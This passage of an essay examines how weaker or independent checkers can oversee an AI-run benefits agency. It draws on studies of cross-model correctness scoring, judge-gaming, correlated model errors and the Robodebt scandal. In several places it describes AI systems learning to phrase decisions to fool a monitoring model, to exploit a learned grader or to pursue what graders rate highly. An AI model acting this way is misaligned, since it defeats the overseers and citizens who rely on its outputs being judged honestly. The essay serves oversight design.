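A checker can be useful without reaching a verdict of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an answer and measured how improbable that model found it. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the second model gives them the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, the score is

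$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

The score for a one-token answer is $1/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability a second model gives that token. An answer with a high score deserves a closer look. Suppose the first model outputs 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 1%, the answer scores 100. The correct year, 1941, would score 1.25 if the second model gave it 80%.

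Gorbett and Jana then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the average was 73%, compared with about 60% for a signal based on the first model's own uncertainty. How far the second model was ahead of the first made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from pairs of the same size by different developers. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers by OLMo-7B, the figure was 90%. Models from different families tend to make different confident mistakes, so one can help detect the other's mistakes.

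On TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words, the lead did matter. The figure was 78% for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small one. A model of similar accuracy from another family often lacks the same fact, and then judges the wrong answer plausible.

These results support using a weak checker less than they appear to, because models of the same size were not equally capable. Qwen scored 72% on the exam and OLMo scored 56%. Gorbett and Jana tested no checker that was worse than the model it checked. The closest case was a TriviaQA pair in which the checker was better by one percentage point, and the method scored 42% there, which is worse than guessing. The ombudsman should therefore get a checker from a different developer than the agency's, but we don't yet know how weak that checker can be.

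On school mathematics, a cruder method worked far better. The second model solved the problem itself, and any difference between the two answers counted as a warning. This method reached 90%, against 62% for the improbability score. But it requires the checker to generate its own answer, so a tool that can't do the agency's work can't use it.

No one in these tests tried to defeat the score. It is sensitive to wording, so if an agency's developers trained its AI against the public's model, the AI could learn to phrase a bad decision in the wording that model predicts.

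### Gradual decline or a threshold

An audit of the whole agency can make up for a gradual decline in the share of errors a checker catches by reviewing more cases. When 1% of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer needs 299 cases, a checker that catches 68% of errors needs 440, and one that catches 17% needs 1,761, as long as somebody confirms whatever the checker flags. A larger sample doesn't help the woman who left work to care for her parent, because she has only one case. If the agency got it wrong, the checker that catches 17% of errors would probably miss the mistake.

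Several findings, however, point to thresholds. The weakest teachers in the chess experiment barely helped their students. On the hardest problems, more skilled checkers were little or no more accurate. Debate, too, seems to help only a judge who can check the critic's objections. The findings that favour a tolerable gap come from easier tasks: problems of medium difficulty, a multiple-choice exam, and tasks where performance levels off at the top.

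How far the checker is behind the institution's AI seems to matter less than whether it is capable enough for the task. A calculator is far less capable than the agency's AI and can still check the payment. But a model almost as good as the agency's could miss that a statistical study of carers left out everyone who had quit, if neither model detects such omissions. Even a small gap may also be too large for judging research proposals.

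A regulator should therefore set a minimum catch rate for each kind of decision rather than a maximum gap in general ability. The ombudsman's test on old refusals uses errors made by officials or older systems. A stronger system's errors are probably harder to see, so the test will make the checker look better than it is. Each time the agency upgrades, the ombudsman needs fresh examples from the new system, with answers that people have established independently.

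### The gap in December 2026

Citizens can rent the same commercial models the agency buys, but the owner can change or withdraw them. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, stays the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a fair measure of how far behind an independent checker has to be.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. On an index that combines many tests, that model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different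 index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The gap is wider in some fields. In cybersecurity, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the same figure in October. The gap also depends on the kind of test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on published tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident. An agency's case files are more like the secret questions, so the headline figures may understate how far behind the public's tools are.

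All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Laboratories also have stronger models they haven't released, such as the internal Claude model that found the fast 3-SAT algorithm, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders can't measure that gap. Although this matters little for a benefits office, which can only buy what is on sale, it is a serious problem when a laboratory runs its own operations on its newest system or a ministry has early access.

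If the lag is only a few months and the agency has committed to its records, the public can check them later with a better tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, and has the same overall score. Anyone with access to the files could then have used it to recheck decisions that the Claude model made in September. The AI Act will require agencies to keep their logs for six months, which would be long enough for that check. Six months would barely be enough for someone who waited for Amazon Ergo, and would be too short in a field where the lag is seven months.

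A late check can win a claimant back pay, or show a regulator that a whole class of refusals was wrong. But by then the agency may have switched to a newer model, so the public would always be checking the previous one. And the woman who lost her income in September would still have gone without it until November.

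## When does checking take as much expertise as doing the work?

A regulator can set a minimum catch rate for arithmetic errors because everybody agrees on the right payment. For refusals that depend on judging good cause, somebody must first decide which were wrong. That takes roughly as much knowledge as the official needed to make them, so checking loses much of its advantage over doing the work.

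### What removes the advantage

Checking most often takes as much expertise as doing the work when nobody has agreed on what a correct answer is. Two officials can accept every fact about the woman who left work to care for her parent and still disagree about whether she had good cause. A checker deciding which of them is right has to weigh the same considerations they did. A formal specification would end the disagreement, but only by deciding in advance what counts as good cause for every carer.

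Outcomes can also take years to appear, or never be observable. Suppose the agency's AI recommends stopping benefits for six months when somebody leaves a job without good cause, and predicts that this will get more people back to work. The effect on employment may take a year or two to show, and the effect on health or debt longer. The effect on a single claimant can never be known, because nobody can observe what she would have done with the money. A checker who can't wait for the results has to predict them, which is the same task the AI performed.

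Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes on the page. Suppose an AI writes a policy paper comparing three ways of tightening the rules on resignations, and every figure is correct. The paper leaves out a separate allowance for carers, which would take most of them out of the scheme. Someone who checks it line by line will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, they have to know what belongs there, which usually means drawing up their own list of options. A checklist helps only with omissions that somebody foresaw.

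Finally, a producer can shape work to look good to its judge. If the ombudsman gives high marks to refusal letters that discuss the claimant's circumstances at length, an agency that keeps its highest-scoring AI will end up with long, sympathetic letters and perhaps the same refusals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says OpenAI's newest flagship is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the training experiments in which a solver learned to fool its judge. Once a decision's appearance is no longer evidence of its quality, the checker has to decide the case again from the file.

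Even in mathematics, checking can take as much expertise as doing the work. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that university students can oversee some AI output with little effort, but need nearly as much competence to oversee other output as to construct it. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually easier than integrating. But checking a mathematical model of an epidemic means judging whether its assumptions suit the disease, and a student who can judge that could probably have built a model. Checking a proof step can be just as demanding. Students often learn to recite the definition of a limit without being able to use it, and those students can't tell whether a proof uses it properly.

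Osano thinks students should delegate to generative AI only what they can verify, because it gives plausible output across the whole range of tasks and doesn't mark where it stops being reliable. In Osano's view, calculators did not cause this problem because they are reliable at what they do and can't formulate a model at all.

The argument rests on worked examples and theories of learning, and Osano leaves open whether people must learn to do something before they can check it. If they must, and the agency's officials stop deciding cases, in twenty years the agency may employ nobody who can tell a good reason from a merely plausible one.

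### Testing AI judges on research proposals

As with policy proposals, experts disagree about what makes a research proposal good, and the results come much later. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

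The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers who took no part in that discussion are right 77% of the time. The figure was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals.

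Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

Before the discussions, human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the discussions to see why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know of earlier work. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for instance about how widely a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

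Some of the models' errors look easier to fix. The models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

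With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank most of the models, and a score somewhat below 50% may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

The comparison was also uneven because only the people had discussed the proposals. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked. Another reader worked out that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so if a model disagreed with the researchers and was right, the test would still count it as wrong.

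A bigger test would have that same last difficulty if its labels were still opinions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels come from reviewers' scores. *TastyBench* instead uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, which its authors suspect is a flawed measure of quality.

Models do far better when an experiment supplies the score. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well they choose such experiments, and the best model beat the human expert baseline. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now leads the test, but suspects that the test mostly measures experimental design and that some answers may have leaked. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better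 questions.

This suggests a division of labour between AI and people. Anthropic considers its automated safety researchers comparatively safe because a benchmark measures whether their fixes work, without relying on fallible human judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) would give such tasks even to untrusted AI, since anyone can read the resulting number, but would leave people to decide which numbers matter. The agency's average waiting time is one such number, but people still have to judge whether a shorter wait is worth more wrongful refusals.

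### Do buyers notice bad products?

People often delegate work they can't judge, and they disagree about how well it goes. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that anyone who thoroughly researched a household purchase, such as a keyboard, refrigerator or water bottle, would usually find flaws that the buyer hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

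One example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere in the house. The buyer feels the cold air at the front and is satisfied. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length over how bad these machines are.

Wentworth expects the same trouble when people delegate research to AI. They won't know what to pay attention to, so the work will have important defects they don't see. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, which would make such defects the exception.

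The reply is that this misstates the claim, which is only that checking is easier than producing. A house full of mediocre goods would be evidence against it only if the owner could more easily have built better ones. Someone who can't spot the faults in a refrigerator is unlikely to design one without them. A commenter on Wentworth's essay adds that a buyer with an hour to spend only wants to end up better off, and that looking into popular products mostly reveals merits the buyer hadn't known about.

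The reply succeeds as a defence of the comparison. But citizens need to know whether they would notice a bad policy at all, and Wentworth's worry about that stands. They may not learn to spot one from experience either. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made the yellow connector can't tell whether the connector was at fault. A benefit scheme that leaves people poorer could have failed in as many places.

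No one has measured how common hidden defects are. Wentworth thinks the question could be tested, though it would take deep research into many products, and nonetheless gives "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right. That seems far too confident. Product testers find some hidden defects for millions of buyers, and one competent laboratory is enough for everyone who reads its report.

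### Choosing the best by an imperfect score

If people can't judge a policy, they may fall back on a score that tracks quality imperfectly. Suppose the agency's AI drafts 100 versions of its guidance on good cause, and a legislature adopts the one that a public model scores highest. Let $P$ be a draft's score and $G$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. If both follow the normal distribution, then

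$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is everything about quality that the score misses. Picking the highest $P$ reveals nothing about $Z$, which therefore averages zero for the winner. The best of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{winner}}]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max P]\approx 0.5\times 2.5=1.25.$$

The legislature believes it has found a draft 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the draft is actually 1.25 above. That is still much better than a random draft. To get one that is truly 2.5 above using the same scoring method, the legislature would have to choose among roughly two million drafts.

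A legislature that knew the correlation could halve its expectations, but only if the score's errors behaved like random noise. A learned judge's errors follow patterns that a search can find. For example, long discussions of a claimant's circumstances may go with careful thought among ordinary drafts, but a search through enough drafts will select the one with the most discussion, whether or not that discussion is thoughtful.

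*Proof-Carrying Cognition* reproduces this with short arithmetic programs. Its learned judge estimated a program's quality from the operations it contained, without running it. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the program the judge scored highest rose to a peak at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, close to the 0.08 of a random program. The judge's score kept rising throughout. Choosing by running the programs gave a true quality of 0.83. In a larger family of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, so the collapse is not inevitable.

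Training a model against a fixed learned judge was worse, with true performance falling by 90% while the judge's score climbed. When the experimenters kept correcting the judge with real results for a tenth of the output, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed judge. In a separate test with real AI judges, a model told to inflate its scores failed, but choosing among honestly written candidates still produced a large gap between score and quality. An overseer should therefore ask how many drafts the agency tried, even if nobody there meant to deceive. The overseer also needs real results to correct the judge, and for a benefits policy those may be years away.

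### Choosing between experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He proposed five sources of evidence, and outsiders could apply each to the agency's AI:

| Evidence | Use with the agency's AI | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether the agency answers its critics' objections | A fluent reply can miss the point |
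| Agreement from other experts | Ask models from other developers | The models learned the same mistake |
| Credentials and appraisals by people who assess experts | Require an accredited test | The test differs from the agency's real cases |
| Interests and biases | Ask who gains from a refusal | A disinterested expert can still be wrong |
| Track record | Compare past predictions with results | The agency has changed its AI since |

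Goldman stresses that agreement among experts counts only if they think for themselves. A guru's thousand followers, who would have agreed whatever the guru believed, add nothing to the guru's opinion, and the same goes for agreement among a thousand copies of one model.

He thought track records might be the best evidence of the five. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The agency could publish predictions that a layperson can check, such as how many of the people it refuses will be in work six months later. Accurate predictions wouldn't show whether the policy is fair, and success at six-month forecasts is only modest evidence about effects that take ten years.

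Outsiders can also break a judgement into parts. Whether the woman had good cause depends partly on how much care her parent needed, whether anyone else could provide it, and whether she asked her employer for shorter hours. A layperson with the documents could check each of these. People may still disagree about how much weight each should carry, as many of the researchers in TASTE did, but at least the disagreement is then in the open. Somebody still has to choose the parts, though, and if they leave out a question, nobody will check it.

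### Evidence from doctors, dentists and repair shops

Economists have studied how well such means work in markets for *credence goods*, which are goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. After an appendectomy, for example, a patient feels much the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Sellers can exploit this by providing too much or too little, or by charging for work they didn't do.

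Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which only the seller knew whether a customer needed the cheap treatment or the expensive one. Making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem helped a great deal. Letting customers see which treatment they had received helped little, if at all, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

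The weak effect of letting customers see the treatment suggests that an audit trail may not be enough. A customer who can see exactly what the expert did still doesn't know whether it was needed. Liability worked because customers could tell from their earnings when a problem hadn't been solved. A claimant can't count on a signal that clear, although a court provides one if it later overturns a refusal.

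Expertise protects buyers. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi (2016) compared births in California and found that mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section than similar mothers who weren't. Their choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the difference. Financial incentives strongly affected how obstetricians treated other patients but hardly affected how they treated doctors. We would expect this pattern if patients need nearly as much knowledge as the expert to resist bad advice.

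Another experiment shows how checking can take less expertise. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended treatment. The researchers needed dental expertise only once, to establish that the patient's teeth required no work. After that, the patient could test each dentist without having any dental expertise.

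A regulator could send the agency invented claims in the same way, mixed in with real ones so that the AI can't recognise them. If a panel of experts had agreed on the answers beforehand, a clerk could mark the results. The method only works for cases on which the experts agree, so it would expose an AI that refuses every carer, but not one that gets the disputed cases wrong.

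## What does a capable checker need besides capability?

A clerk with an answer key might catch an AI that refuses every carer, but somebody still has to act on the result. Australia ran an automated welfare scheme for about four years with a flaw that could be seen by doing simple division. Officials saw the flaw before the scheme began, and many other people saw it later.

The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple data-matching software and no AI in today's sense. The checkers were clearly capable enough to check it, so it is a good test of what else a checker needs.

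### Dividing by 26

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. From January to June she studied and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The software would have divided the $26,000 on her tax record by 26 and treated her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. The software would calculate an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 over the half-year. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring her bill to $5,720, although she owed nothing.

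The Royal Commission into Robodebt describes how this worked in its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. Robodebt set out to cover 866,857 cases and left recipients to disprove the debt. People who didn't reply got a debt based on averaging, as did many who logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

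*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the final count at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation.

### Who saw the flaw

Two departments were involved. Human Services ran the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for the policy behind it. The Royal Commission's overview and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) record a long series of warnings:

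| When | Who objected to averaging | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2014 | A policy official and a lawyer at Social Services | The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and the main welfare charities' council | Ministers defended the scheme, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation |
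| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Human Services didn't appeal, and the ruling stayed unpublished |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The policy official wrote in 2014 that he couldn't see how anyone could defend such debts in a tribunal or court. Two of his colleagues, who had heard the idea in meetings, thought it laughable or so bad they wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services. That department's own trial of averaging on 2010–11 records had produced a debt in 94% of cases, a rate high enough that it might have raised suspicion.

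Peter Whiteford, a social policy academic, spotted the problem from outside in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

Investigators disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The Royal Commission referred six people for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official from each department had deliberately misled others, and it cleared the other four. Either way, better checking tools would not have stopped the scheme, because the people who understood the flaw lacked something other than the ability to find it.

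### Records and reasons

Recipients saw an annual income figure, but the debt notices didn't explain how the software used it. One sentence saying that the software had divided their income for the year by 26 would have been enough.

The Ombudsman had better access but still didn't see that the 2014 legal advice applied to the scheme. When he asked for legal advice from before the scheme began, Social Services sent him that advice but held back the instructions its lawyers had received. Officials told him the advice concerned an earlier version of the proposal, which had since changed. The instructions would have shown that the lawyers had considered essentially the same scheme. Access to a document may therefore not be enough if the checker can't see the question it was written to answer.

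Other outsiders waited much longer. In 2017, Justin Warren, a transparency advocate, asked for 12 documents about the scheme. According to The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* (2022), a tribunal released one of them in December 2022, three years after the government gave up averaging.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended ending the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, but the government rejected this. Carney thinks an agency could still hide the workings of a similar scheme today. A 2024 amendment to Australia's privacy law may require an agency to disclose that it automates decisions, but not how. Tamper-evident logs and proofs of calculation can show that records are genuine,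 but they don't give anyone a right to see those records.

### Independence from the institution and its AI

In January 2017 the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and invited comments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that a Human Services official told colleagues the department had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". The official added that the Ombudsman was short of time, so his staff could copy and paste much of the wording the department suggested.

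The published report concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited it against journalists, academics and a Senate committee. The investigation was probably worse than no investigation, because it gave the department an answer to later critics.

A checker also has to decide for itself what to ask. The software divided correctly every time, so an inspector who reran the department's rules on the department's data would have confirmed every debt. Social Services asked its own lawyer whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort", and she answered yes, "on a general basis", without details of the data involved. Someone needed to ask whether an annual total can show what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

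An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI-run institution it checks, even if nobody influences the checker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models came from three companies, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together.

That greatly reduces the value of a second or third opinion. If $n$ forecasters have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have error correlation $r$, then the error variance of their average is

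$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

Averaging three forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated leaves a third of the original variance. Averaging three models whose errors correlate at $r=0.77$ leaves 85%, and even a thousand such models couldn't reduce it below 77%. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.2, averaging three people leaves 47%. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, and forecasters can share errors just because the same events surprise them all.

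*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture, or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' errors overlap more as capability grows, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, a regulator and an agency that both keep buying the best models will have models that make increasingly similar errors.

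This modestly favours weaker checkers, since an older model may fail in different places, although it will also fail more often. Even if a regulator's model comes from a different developer than the agency's, the regulator shouldn't count agreement between the two as independent confirmation until it has measured how often both are wrong on the same cases.

### Attention

Elizabeth Bundy ran internal reviews of welfare decisions at Human Services. She told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against averaging, and that 13,000 decisions a year were too many to read, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 50 every working day. A small language model could sort through them in an afternoon and pick out every ruling that mentions averaging. Of everything a checker needs, the attention to read every decision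 is probably the easiest for cheap AI to supply.

Getting people to pay attention is harder when they review a machine's decisions one at a time. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The reviewer also makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they rely on it.

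Experience only partly protects a checker from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their assessments were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%, even though they all had the images and the skill to read them.

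By contrast, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. But the result doesn't show that participants reviewed the advice well, since people can defer to human experts too.

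An agency can measure a reviewer's attention by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. It can also have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. Both methods take up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

### Authority to stop a decision

Carney's March 2017 ruling cancelled one person's debt. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it between 2016 and 2022. The department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income.

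The department never appealed, because a higher level of the tribunal would have heard the appeal, and that level usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 somebody recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. An institution can avoid a general ruling this way for as long as it can afford to give in to the few who sue.

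Kyrou, a judge, set out how a replacement tribunal would close these gaps. The new tribunal must publish decisions with important legal conclusions and can compel an agency to attend hearings. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou believes such a tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

Carney is less confident. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so an equally inaccurate but lawful scheme might have survived. Carney thinks the reforms help individuals correct errors but do much less about the reasons governments adopt such schemes, above all the promised savings.

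A weak checker probably shouldn't be able to overturn decisions on its own, because it will often be wrong. But it could be allowed to delay them when delay does little harm. If a public tool flags a debt, the agency could wait to collect until a person has looked at it, and a mistake by the tool would cost the government a few weeks' interest. Stopping a benefit payment on the same evidence would be much riskier.

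### Waiting for the alarm

Some arrangements reduce how much the overseer has to know. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) described two ways for the US Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks some of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and examines the decisions they complain about. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time and effort and direct it to problems voters care about.

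Alarms rely on the affected people to find errors, and each of them knows their own case better than any inspector. They are suited to errors that a system repeats. If a system wrongs 100,000 people in the same way and one in a thousand complains, the overseer receives about 100 similar complaints. At that rate, 50 unrelated mistakes that each affect one person have about a 5% chance of producing any complaint.

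For complaints to work as a check, victims have to know that something is wrong and be able to complain without much difficulty or risk. Somebody with authority then has to investigate properly. In Robodebt, many people did complain, and the Ombudsman responded within weeks, but he relied on the departments' explanations. Other victims never complained, because they assumed the government's figure was right or no longer had the payslips to disprove it. Human Services' website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the debts could go back five years or more.

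Some wrongs prompt no complaint. If an agency's chatbot wrongly tells a carer that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and she won't know that she has lost anything. An overseer needs to look for these cases, for example by checking a random sample of conversations or by posing as claimants who ask the same question. AI also makes complaints easy to write, so an overseer may need a good filter to find the genuine ones.

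### Letting rivals supply the evidence

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who depends on information from people with a stake in the outcome. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

Suppose a tribunal has to set a monthly payment, and the full evidence supports $600. If the evidence presented so far supports $300, the claimant gains by producing what is missing. If it supports $800, the agency does. One side always has something useful left to reveal until the evidence presented supports $600. The tribunal can be quite naive about what each side is hiding, provided that both know all the evidence and want opposite things.

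Debate between AI systems relies on a similar idea and also needs an independent opponent. According to Milgrom and Roberts, the parties' interests are opposed enough when, for every wrong decision, at least one informed party prefers the right one. Adding parties doesn't help if none of them meets that condition.

By 2017, nobody the Ombudsman relied on for the scheme's legal history had both the legal advice and a reason to challenge the scheme. Social Services had objected to averaging in 2014, but once the scheme had begun and attracted public anger, both departments had reasons to defend it. The Ombudsman therefore heard the same account from two well-informed sources. Recipients had a reason to challenge the scheme but didn't have the legal advice. The same thing could happen if an agency and its AI supplier both want to keep a contract and are the only ones who have seen the system's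 error rates.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that a decision-maker with only one informed party can manage by assuming the worst about anything that party withholds. An Ombudsman following this rule would have treated the missing instructions as damaging until he saw them. But the rule works only if the checker knows what information the party has and what it wants, so it requires a more sophisticated checker than competition between informed parties does.

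### An AI minister and a public algorithm

Public procurement looks well suited to both designs, because a firm that loses a contract knows the market, wants the decision reversed and will read the winner's bid closely. But if the bidders have agreed to take turns winning, none of them will complain, and taxpayers won't know they are overpaying.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be minister for public procurement and would assess each bid independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. Tirfax News described a target of making 95% of the procurement process AI-powered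 by 2026, using a system developed with Microsoft.

Outsiders seem to have been able to check very little of this. They have seen Diella's avatar address parliament, and they have seen a lawsuit over its appearance. The actor Anila Bisha says she never consented to the use of her face and voice, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). No independent body appears to have rerun any of Diella's assessments. The promise of no corruption is also a universal claim that covers more than the software. Even if nobody can bribe Diella, an official can still take money for writing a tender's requirements to suit one firm.

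The Swedish town of Trelleborg shows that a public body can be more open, although the town's software is much simpler. Since 2017 it has used a program that follows fixed rules to decide some applications for social assistance. When the town refused to release the source code, the journalist Fredrik Ramel appealed, and a court ruled in 2020 that the code was a public document. With a system like Diella, a losing bidder would learn much less from the code alone. The bidder would also need the criteria, the inputs and the reasons for the award, and a court or regulator that could reopen it.
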